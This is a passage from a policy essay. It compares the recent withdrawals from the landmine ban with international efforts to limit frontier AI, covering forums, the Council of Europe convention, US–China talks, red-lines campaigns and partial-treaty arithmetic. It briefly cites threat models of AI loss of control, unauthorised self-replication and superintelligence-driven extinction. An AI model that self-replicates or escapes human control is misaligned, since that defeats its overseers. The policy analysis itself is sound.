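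The military case for Lithuania laying mines depends on whether they would help slow an invasion. They would help about as much if Russia gave up its own mines, so unequal rules are not by themselves a good reason to lay them. Lithuania argued in its notice that mines would help slow an invasion as part of defensive lines that include physical barriers. It also expected them to wear down enemy soldiers psychologically.

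Lithuania observed that Russia, which is outside the mine ban treaty, had mined Ukraine even though Ukraine was a member. A state on Russia's border therefore accepts the treaty's restrictions without getting protection from Russia's army.

### The reply

Campaigners answer that mines have little military value and mostly hurt civilians, as the Red Cross did in its 1996 study. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, notes that civilians made up 90 percent of recorded casualties in 2024 and that almost half of them were children.

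The casualty figures include improvised mines and old ordnance, so they are a weaker argument against a marked minefield on the Lithuanian border than against mines in general. Lithuania has promised fences, warning signs, records of mined areas and clearance as soon as active fighting stops, but these promises are far harder for an army to keep during a retreat than on a quiet border.

Neither side has proved its case on the military value of antipersonnel mines. The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, so the five countries could always lay those. The dispute is over how much antipersonnel mines would add, and none of the five withdrawal notices contains evidence on that. The five governments claim only that mines would help delay an invader. Rune Dale-Andresen of Norwegian People's Aid said that no war is won with a weapon that mainly harms civilians, which may be true but does not refute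 that claim.

MAG, another mine clearance charity, called the neighbours' fears legitimate but opposed the withdrawals. It asked the departing states to keep following the ban's norms after they left.

Campaigners also worry about damage to other humanitarian law. When Finland began to withdraw, Esther Major of Amnesty International said the move undermined a global consensus on limiting civilian harm (Amnesty International, *Finland*, 2025). Lithuania's exit from two treaties within ten months gives this worry some support. But Poland and the Baltic states reaffirmed the laws of war in their notices, and Finland said it would keep supporting the treaty's humanitarian goals (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025).

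Lithuania still has to obey some rules on mines. The treaties it promised to respect include the CCW's weaker mines protocol of 1996. Because that protocol survived, a state that leaves the ban is still bound by a lower standard.

### Had these states internalized the norm?

Perhaps the five governments never internalized the ban. Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality* that neither Estonia nor Latvia originally signed the treaty. The three Baltic states became bound by it between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO and the European Union, and Finland and Poland waited until 2012. That timing suggests that some of them joined partly to fit in with other states, one of the motives Finnemore and Sikkink give for adopting a norm during a cascade. The lopsided votes to leave also suggest that few politicians felt strongly about the ban.

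Latvia obeyed the Mine Ban Treaty for twenty years and finished destroying its stockpile in 2010. A government that had fully internalized the norm against mines would have done the same, but so would one that simply had no use for mines in peacetime. Observers can tell the two apart only when a threat appears, so the claim that a state never internalized the norm is hard to test, even though it is easy to make after the state has left.

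García Iommi's idea of regression, in which an accepted norm weakens, fits the exits better, but only in one region. Of the eight members that had a land border with Russia in 2025, five left (3 percent of the total membership), Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, and Norway and Russia's ally Belarus made no change. None of the other 158 members has left.

Having a neighbour that uses mines does not seem to be enough to make a state leave the mine ban. Bangladesh and Thailand both remain members, although they border Myanmar, a non-party whose army uses mines heavily. Russia's neighbours differ from them in fearing a full-scale invasion.

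Norway shows that even this fear does not always make a state leave. Like the five states that left, it belongs to NATO, but it kept the ban and objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Norway hosted the talks that produced the treaty, so its officials may be more committed to the norm. It may also need mines less, because its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities.

The departing governments' statements suggest that they were making an exception to the ban on mines more than rejecting it. Poland withdrew "with deep regret" and called the treaty vital, while Estonia described its decision as limited and proportionate. Latvia (2025) told the other members that it had to balance ideals against an imminent threat. Such statements are easy to make, and Article 20 requires departing states to explain their withdrawal anyway. But it does not require them to praise the treaty,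 and a government that saw nothing wrong with mines would have had less reason to do so.

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that several members called on the five to reverse their decisions, and that 101 Nobel laureates sent the treaty's president an appeal. If the norm were dying, other states might not have objected. On balance, the evidence suggests that most members still hold the norm, but that governments abandon it when they expect to be invaded.

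Varda and Popadić (2025), in *Do Wishes Matter?*, reach a similar view by studying states that never joined. They argue that national security limits how far norm entrepreneurs can get, and propose banning only "dumb" mines, which do not disarm themselves, so that the major powers could join. Such a rule might also have kept the five states that left, but it would have allowed newer mines in the 161 states that have so far managed without any. Norway's decision to stay is also a problem for the theory, because "national security" can explain staying as well as leaving once the decision is known.

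### How an outsider can undo a commitment

A state outside a treaty can escape its rules, and its conduct can also lead members to leave. This can happen even if a member's values don't change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going without mines would do a state 100 points of harm if it were invaded and none otherwise, while leaving the treaty would do it 5 points of harm through criticism and danger to its own civilians. The state is better off staying if it thinks the chance of invasion is below 5 percent. If a war next door raises its estimate from 1 percent to 10 percent, the expected harm of staying rises from 1 point to 10, so it leaves, although it dislikes mines as much as before. A member far from the war, with an estimate of 0.1 percent, has no reason to follow.

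Russia's conduct probably affected more than states' estimates of risk. Its heavy use of mines in Ukraine may have persuaded other armies that mines were worth having, and the invasion made allies more forgiving of governments that wanted them back. Leaving as a group would have made withdrawal easier still, since no single country had to take all the criticism. The withdrawals resemble a norm cascade in reverse, though by December 2026 they had not spread beyond Russia's neighbours.

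## Where frontier AI commitments are made and who campaigns for stricter ones

The coalitions that banned landmines and cluster munitions took up subjects that governments were already discussing in the CCW. By contrast, no international body has a mandate to write binding limits on the most capable AI models, so states that oppose such limits have had no draft to block.

Governments discuss frontier AI in about half a dozen forums, most of which can only produce reports or voluntary statements. The exception is the Council of Europe, whose convention on AI is the only binding AI treaty that states have negotiated in a smaller forum. The convention deals more with human rights than with dangerous capabilities, and it had not entered into force by late October 2026.

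| Forum | Members | How it decides | Legal force | Safety content | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Experts write the reports | None | Evidence on capabilities and risks | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Co-chairs summarise the discussion | None | One of four themes | First session, July 2026 |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Each government chooses whether to endorse | None | Strong at first, thinner since | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 |
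| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten, including the United States but not China | Voluntary cooperation | None | Methods for testing models | New name, December 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to states worldwide | Ministers adopted the text; each state ratifies | Binding on parties once in force | Risks to human rights and democracy | One ratification by October 2026 |
| US–China talks | Two | Both must agree | None so far | Incidents and human control | Spoken understanding on military AI, November 2026 |

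### Forums with nothing to block

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records. The panel assesses evidence but does not recommend policy. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and campaigners. The Assembly restricted both to non-military uses of AI.

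The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in their own name, so governments never had to agree on a text. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the first two points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can build and govern AI.

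Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the organisers with hearing from countries that such meetings usually neglect. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they point out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the harms discussed were already well documented. They also regret the absence of the United States. Attending would not have committed the US to anything, so its absence suggests that it objects to the UN handling the subject at all, not only to binding rules.

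The AI summits became less ambitious between 2023 and 2025. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, ministers promised that by the next summit they would work out the point at which a model's risks become severe, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to endorse it.

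In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration on inclusive and human-centred AI. The philosopher Floridi notes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that the declaration assigned no responsibilities and created no monitoring. Support for the summit texts has grown as their safety content has shrunk. This looks like the trade-off between strict rules and many members, although part of the change came from hosts who cared more about economic development. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

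The network of AI safety institutes does more technical work. Ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 to compare ways of testing advanced models. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". A treaty would need people who can measure whether a model breaks a rule, and the network is training some of them, but it has no power to stop a company from building or releasing anything.

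These forums have stalled differently from the CCW, where most states wanted to negotiate and a few refused. The General Assembly could open treaty talks on frontier AI by majority vote, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016, but it has instead created two bodies that cannot negotiate.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* lists the negotiators as the 46 members, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan but not China.

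Parties to the convention must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people who suffer serious harm a way to complain. They must also consider whether particular uses call for a moratorium or a ban. This is the closest the convention comes to a red line, and each party decides for itself whether a use warrants one. The convention does not limit how capable a model may become.

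The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, including nearly everything a frontier developer does, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose.

Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, calls this clause an opt-out and traces it to the United States and its non-European allies. In Javadi's account, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered only federal agencies, and American negotiators wanted the treaty to take the same approach. The European Union had just written an AI Act that covered both public bodies and companies, but it gave way because the United States might otherwise have left the talks. "Opt-out" is slightly too strong, since a party that picks the alternative must still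 address the risks from private companies. But it need not apply the specific obligations to those companies, and a government could describe quite weak measures as appropriate.

Three signatories have formally declared how they will address private companies under the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway and the European Union will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will do this through its AI Act, so ratifying added little to what companies there already had to do.

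The convention also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore does not clearly apply to a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory.

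### Who was in the room

Javadi reports that the negotiators excluded non-governmental organisations from the drafting group at the request of the United States. The 68 representatives of civil society and industry who took part in the wider deliberations could comment on a draft but could not observe the drafting.

Campaigners had much closer access to the landmine and cluster munition talks than to the talks on the AI convention. Nobody can know whether similar access would have changed the convention, but it would at least have made asking for an exemption more embarrassing, because campaigners would have known which states were asking.

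### Signatures, ratifications and the price of a signature

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The signatories include Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States.

Only the European Union has ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Union ratified on 15 May 2026, and a copy of the Dutch Treaty Database saved on 23 October shows no other ratification.

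The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member, so all three were still missing. The convention would take effect on the first day of the month after three months had passed since the fifth ratification. If four more states ratified in December 2026, it could bind its parties from April 2027 at the earliest.

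The landmine treaty received forty ratifications in about nine months, while the AI convention had one after more than two years. The comparison is a little unfair, because that one ratification, by the European Union, covers a market of 27 countries. Still, Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway had not ratified the convention by late October 2026, even though it requires them to give up no weapons and make no large sacrifice.

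Accommodating the United States secured its signature on the first day, but signing did not bind it to the convention's terms. Biden left office four months later. In November 2026 President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). American support for the convention depended on one administration, but the weaker clause on companies remains and is as hard to change as any treaty text.

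The concession also gave Canada, Israel and Japan the flexibility they wanted, and all three signed. Governments can still choose the strict option, as Norway did, so the clause did not reduce every country's obligations to the American level. It resembles Gilligan's arrangement, in which states accept different duties under one treaty. The United States is not responsible for the defence exclusion either, because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside its remit.

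The landmine coalition refused the exceptions the United States wanted, so it kept a rule without loopholes but the United States did not join. The Council of Europe granted exceptions in its AI treaty, but the United States has not yet ratified it and the treaty still lacks a strict rule on companies. A future president could still ratify the treaty, so the exceptions may eventually help bring the United States in.

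Javadi thought the UN would most plausibly adopt a strict, binding treaty that the major powers would refuse to join, as they had refused to join the nuclear ban. He preferred this to a weak agreement that everyone joined. Governments instead agreed in September 2024 on a non-binding Global Digital Compact, which led to the panel and the Dialogue. Javadi had considered a non-binding Compact unlikely because blocking a binding one would damage the image of the leading AI powers, but the damage seems to have been small.

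### The American–Chinese talks

The United States has shown more interest in bilateral talks with China. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The United States and China agreed on a form for their AI talks in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which agree on a standing dialogue about risks and benefits, a next exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still called it AI.

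Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments did not explain what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on that line in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. Nobody has reported American and Chinese officials drafting a limit on frontier models.

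Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The account mentions no agreement on military AI.

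The next day, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These are different rules, because an officer who approved a campaign but left thousands of individual targets to software would break the first and satisfy the second. Bessent also did not describe any way to check compliance.

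The understanding also had no visible effect on American diplomacy elsewhere. In the same week, the United States helped block treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Days earlier, its Commerce Department had acted to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centres in five other countries. Bessent argued that the two countries could compete for AI supremacy and still agree to require a human decision before a major attack. He may be right, since rivals have made arms control agreements before, although those agreements were usually written.

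The bilateral talks are the only current forum limited to the two critical states, the United States and China. This solves the problem of a major power being absent, but other countries that might suffer from an AI accident have no seat. In Braithwaite and Drahos's terms, this is forum-shifting by the powerful, since the United States stayed away from a UN meeting with 163 delegations and took up AI risk with the one government it regards as a serious competitor. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

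### The call for red lines

Campaigners have asked for much more than any of these forums has offered. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Three research organisations had prepared it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

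More than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations signed at the launch. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a few employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, also signed, but they no longer had the authority to commit their countries.

The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not settle what the lines should be. The organisers offered examples, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons and forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission. They also proposed building on existing treaties and on promises companies had already made, an approach Price calls grafting.

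The campaigners left the red lines undefined, so people with different fears about AI could sign the same statement. The 2007 promise to ban cluster munitions was similarly vague, but the governments Norway had convened then had to agree on what it meant. The red-lines campaigners had no such conference to settle the meaning of theirs.

Two days after the launch, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The summit in New Delhi and the Global Dialogue in Geneva both ended without agreement on red lines. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not produced the agreement the campaigners had asked for. Bessent's understanding on military operations overlaps with one of their concerns, but it is unwritten and involves only two governments.

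### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a shorter and more radical demand on 22 October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them.

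More than 800 public figures signed at first, and over 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. Hinton and Bengio were again among them. The more unusual signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Like the landmine campaign, the statement would reverse the burden of proof, by requiring companies to show that their systems are safe before building them. It is otherwise less of a plan than the call for red lines, because it sets no deadline, names no forum and leaves open how anyone would recognise a forbidden project before its developers finished it.

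The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. A campaign group commissioned the poll, and most respondents had probably thought little about the question before being asked. Even if the figure is accurate, it predicts little about policy. In 1996 most Americans also favoured joining a landmine ban, but their government never joined one.

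Later campaigns have sought support from officeholders. By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and peers had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In August 2026, Aneja and Gupta called for the UN Dialogue to work towards enforceable red lines, mandatory disclosure by frontier companies and practical tools for national regulators. Prominent people in politics and technology also called for stricter regulation in the weeks before the September summit between Trump and Xi. This pressure may have helped put an incident channel on the agenda, though the timing is the only evidence.

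### Where the proposed norms stand

Finnemore and Sikkink's stages describe what states do, so a petition can show that a norm has energetic entrepreneurs but not that it has spread. The four proposals below differ widely in how energetically people have campaigned for them and how far they have spread among states.

| Proposed norm | Support from scientists, companies and the public | Commitments by states | Stage |
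|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks | 16 companies promised frameworks in Seoul | Law in the European Union and some other places; voluntary internationally | Late emergence |
| A human decides on major military action | Long campaigns by disarmament groups | The United States and China, by Bessent's account; nothing in writing | Emergence |
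| International red lines with enforcement | Ten Nobel laureates, 200 public figures and 70 organisations at launch | No agreement | Early emergence |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and publicly accepted | More than 100,000 signatures; a majority in one American poll | No international commitment | Early emergence |

The norm of testing models and publishing safety frameworks has gone furthest because it is the least demanding. Companies can meet it and continue to build larger models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to write frameworks much like those promised in Seoul. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

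The norm about military decisions is the only one that both critical states have reportedly endorsed, but that is not enough to place it further along. In 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding continued human control over nuclear weapons. A government that accepts a rule in a private meeting but opposes it in a public vote has not clearly adopted it. The United States may be willing to bind itself to China but not to the rest of the world.

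Neither of the last two proposals shows the main sign of a cascade, which is governments adopting a norm without domestic pressure. Opponents' behaviour also suggests that no cascade is under way. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that need careful management. Governments often deny the problem when a norm first emerges, but Trump acknowledged it, rejected strict rules as a response and promised to prevent them. This makes the United States an active antipreneur in Bloomfield's sense.

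It is hard to name anything a government could do that would clearly violate the New Delhi Declaration. If no conduct counts as a violation, nobody can criticise a government for breaking the declaration, and socialization cannot change how governments behave. Counting endorsements gives a much more hopeful picture, because the 88 countries and organisations behind the declaration probably include more than a third of the world's states, the level at which Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm may tip.

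The most important state's record has also worsened. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, but it refused to endorse the Paris statement in 2025 and stayed out of the Global Dialogue in 2026. This is not regression in García Iommi's sense, because the United States had never accepted a firm norm to retreat from. Still, it means campaigners had more access to the American government before they made their strongest demands than afterwards.

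### Do urgent declarations weaken norms?

Floridi argues that all this activity can do harm because each declaration without enforcement reduces the value of the others, much as printing money reduces the value of a currency. He calls this normative inflation. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop listening because the boy lies about the wolf. Floridi writes that the warnings about AI are true every time, but people stop listening because they have learned that nobody will act on them.

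He describes three ways this happens. Constant claims of historic urgency wear out people's attention. Summits that change nothing make AI governance look like a performance, and the distrust spreads to other institutions. Companies and governments face the same incentives as before, so they attend and sign without changing what they do. Some powerful actors may even encourage weak texts because they help prevent binding ones. The public sees all this activity and assumes that somebody is in charge.

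Floridi considers voluntary texts useful when they prepare the way for binding law rather than replace it. He suggests four signs that a text does this: a date for review, a stated path and timetable towards a binding instrument, duties for named actors, and some monitoring. He judges that the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi fail this test. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles, which governments follow up through an existing system of peer review.

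The harsh verdict on Seoul is debatable. Sixteen named companies accepted specific tasks there, and similar tasks now appear in European regulation. Nobody has shown that the pledges caused the regulation, but in this case, at least, a voluntary commitment came before a binding one.

Floridi himself gives other examples. Decades of non-binding frameworks shaped the European Union's data protection law. Its AI Act drew on principles from two expert groups, one that he led and one that he sat on. The nuclear powers did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. By comparison, three years of AI summits is too short a time to justify giving up.

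He answers that AI changes in months and that nobody in international politics can do what the European Union did at home. Data protection had a dominant regulator, a clear subject and a triggering event, whereas frontier AI is a diffuse subject and the states best placed to regulate it have strong reasons not to. This is a good argument against expecting the European pattern to repeat, but it does not establish that the declarations are making things worse.

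His evidence for that claim is thinner. He relies on research showing that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows, which may not hold for governments. He also cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, as a harm that occurred despite official AI principles. But Australia published its AI ethics principles in November 2019, when the scheme was almost over. His history of the technology industry can also support the opposite conclusion, because years of empty corporate codes ended in binding European law, perhaps because the codes' failure had become so obvious.

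He also mentions Oona Hathaway's disputed finding that some governments' human rights records were worse after they ratified binding treaties. If the finding is right, legal force alone doesn't solve the problem, and a ratified AI convention without serious follow-up could create the same false comfort as a summit declaration.

Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. So far the international record supports him, though it is short. The objection also applies to the campaigners, who set a public deadline of the end of 2026. Axworthy accompanied his deadline with an invitation to a signing in Canada, but the organisers of the red-lines call had no treaty conference to offer. If they now choose a later date, they will have to persuade governments that have just seen the first deadline approach without facing any consequences.

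## Whether frontier AI limits can work without the United States and China

The landmine ban spread without the United States, but some norms need a particular country's support. Finnemore and Sikkink consider Britain and France essential to the near-universal acceptance of the first Geneva Convention in Europe. Whether the United States and China are similarly essential to a limit on frontier AI depends mostly on how much frontier AI development happens there.

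### Where the models and the chips are

American companies build the best models, and Chinese companies are a few months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading public model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. An earlier Claude model had reached that level 93 days before. Laboratories may have stronger unreleased models.

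Other countries are further behind. In October 2026 independent tests ranked Mistral Large 4, from a French company, as the best model made outside the United States and China. It still trailed open models from four Chinese companies, as Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The preview version came 64th out of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). It did best in cybersecurity, so a coalition rule on hacking ability would restrain at least one serious developer.

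Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the location of those chips is a second measure of which countries matter. The research group Epoch AI has estimated it in several ways. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where chips ended up, an older dataset covers large computing clusters, and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers which companies own the chips.

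| Measure of AI computing power | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Large clusters in May 2025, by location | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Chips at the end of 2025, by owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most 24% |

The last column is the total minus the two countries' shares, so it includes governments that would never join a coalition. In the ownership figures, the American share counts only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so "everyone else" includes smaller American owners. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips.

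The American lead in computing power is growing. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, leaving 22 percent for all other countries, including China.

A coalition of every state except the United States and China would cover between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI computing power, measured by where the hardware is located, but a far smaller share of frontier work. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

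The United States and China are critical states for any rule that applies only to the most capable models. By the arithmetic of the earlier ten-state model, even a coalition with 18 percent of the activity would need a limit more than five and a half times as strict as a consensus text to match its effect.

### Does one holdout defeat any limit?

The strongest version of this claim comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that a halt must cover all countries, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

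A calculation shows when this is right. Suppose each developer has some probability *p* of causing a disaster over a given period, and the risks are independent. The chance that every developer avoids disaster is the product of the (1 − *p*) terms, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − Π(1 − *p*). Now suppose a treaty binds two of five developers and makes them completely safe. The probabilities below are invented.

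| Risk from each developer | At least one disaster, no treaty | At least one disaster, two bound | Expected disasters, no treaty | Expected disasters, two bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 12% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 3 | 1.8 |

A developer that stays outside the treaty defeats its limit only if that developer is very dangerous. If each developer has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster, the treaty removes more than a third of the danger even though most developers stay outside. If the chance is 60 percent, the treaty achieves almost nothing, because any one of the three developers outside it will probably cause a disaster.

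The value of a partial treaty also depends on whether the world can recover from a disaster. The expected number of disasters falls by 40 percent in both cases. Preventing two in every five is worth a great deal at any level of risk if the disasters are large cyberattacks, but if the first disaster kills everyone, only the chance of having one matters. MIRI has extinction in mind, so someone more worried about misuse could accept its reasoning and still want a partial treaty.

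The optimistic case is weaker over longer periods. If each developer has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 50 percent after about 3.4 years with five developers and about 5.7 years with three. Over ten years, the risk is 87 percent without the treaty and 71 percent with it. The partial treaty therefore delays the 50 percent point by a little over two years, which is useful only if somebody uses that time to make the remaining developers safer.

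The example also overstates the coalition's effect. It treats the risks as independent, but developers use similar methods and may share the same flaw. If they would all fail together or not at all, the total risk is 4 percent with or without the treaty. The example also assumes that the treaty binds developers as dangerous as those outside it. A coalition without the United States and China would more likely bind a weaker developer that poses less risk. If four developers outside the treaty each pose a 4 percent risk and one inside poses a 0.5 percent risk, making the one inside perfectly safe lowers the total risk from 15.5 to 15.1 percent.

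### Racing and relocation

Developers outside the treaty might hurry to take advantage of their rivals' restraint and spend less on safety. In the 4 percent example, the three outsiders would cancel the whole benefit if the risk from each rose to about 6.6 percent. They might instead relax because they have fewer competitors, but that is unlikely if the treaty binds only companies they were already beating. Scher and colleagues mention Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, who has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A treaty among middle powers gives him no reason to change his mind.

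Developers in treaty states might move to countries outside the treaty. If one of the two bound developers relocates and works as before, the risk in the 4 percent example is 15 percent instead of 12, and if both go, it returns to 18. Developers could also move their computing without moving their staff, since they often rent computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon. A French company could train its next model in Texas unless French law also covered its training runs abroad. Any estimate of how many developers would leave is a guess, because it would depend on how strict the limit was and what else they would lose by going.

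Open-weight models are another problem for a partial limit. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, people inside the coalition can download them. Their governments can forbid certain uses, but cannot undo the training or recall every copy.

### How AI compares with landmines

| Feature | Antipersonnel mines | Frontier AI | Which is easier to limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Tens of thousands of known survivors | Hard to trace to one model; the worst harms have not happened | Mines |
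| What to ban | A device that a person sets off | Training above a certain size, as a stand-in for danger | Mines |
| Military and economic value | Low for most armies, and a small trade | High for both | Mines |
| Developers or producers | At least 50 countries had made them | A few private companies, mostly in two countries | AI, if those two countries agree |
| Speed of change | Slow | Very fast | Mines |
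| Checking compliance | Small weapons that are easy to hide | Large training runs need large computing sites | AI |
| Danger to the owner | Limited | Loss of control would hurt the country that built the system | AI |

Landmine survivors could argue for the ban from experience, but the disaster MIRI fears has no victims yet, so campaigners for AI limits have to rely on forecasts and on smaller incidents whose relevance a government can dispute. An accident might provide better evidence if it were serious enough to frighten governments but not so serious that a treaty would come too late.

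The greatest difference between antipersonnel mines and frontier AI is probably their value. Few armies and no major company depended on mines, while the Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments to put almost $1 trillion into data centres for advanced AI. A government that stopped the largest training runs would upset investors and generals, and would worry about losing its technical lead.

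Rapid growth in computing power also makes the negotiators' task harder. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales of computing power would rise about ninefold in the two years and five months that the landmine ban took to enter into force, and 29-fold in the three years and eight months that the cluster munitions ban took. A technical limit that delegates chose at the opening meeting could be badly out of date by the time it became law, so an AI treaty would need a way to revise its limits without a new round of ratifications.

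Private ownership makes AI limits harder to impose in one way and easier in another. Mine treaties often restrained governments' own arsenals, whereas an AI treaty would require governments to restrain companies that have the money and expertise to resist. But there are few of these companies. Epoch AI calculates that the five American firms in the ownership figures held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The US government could regulate all five through domestic law, whereas no single government could have regulated all the mine producers, which were spread over dozens of countries.

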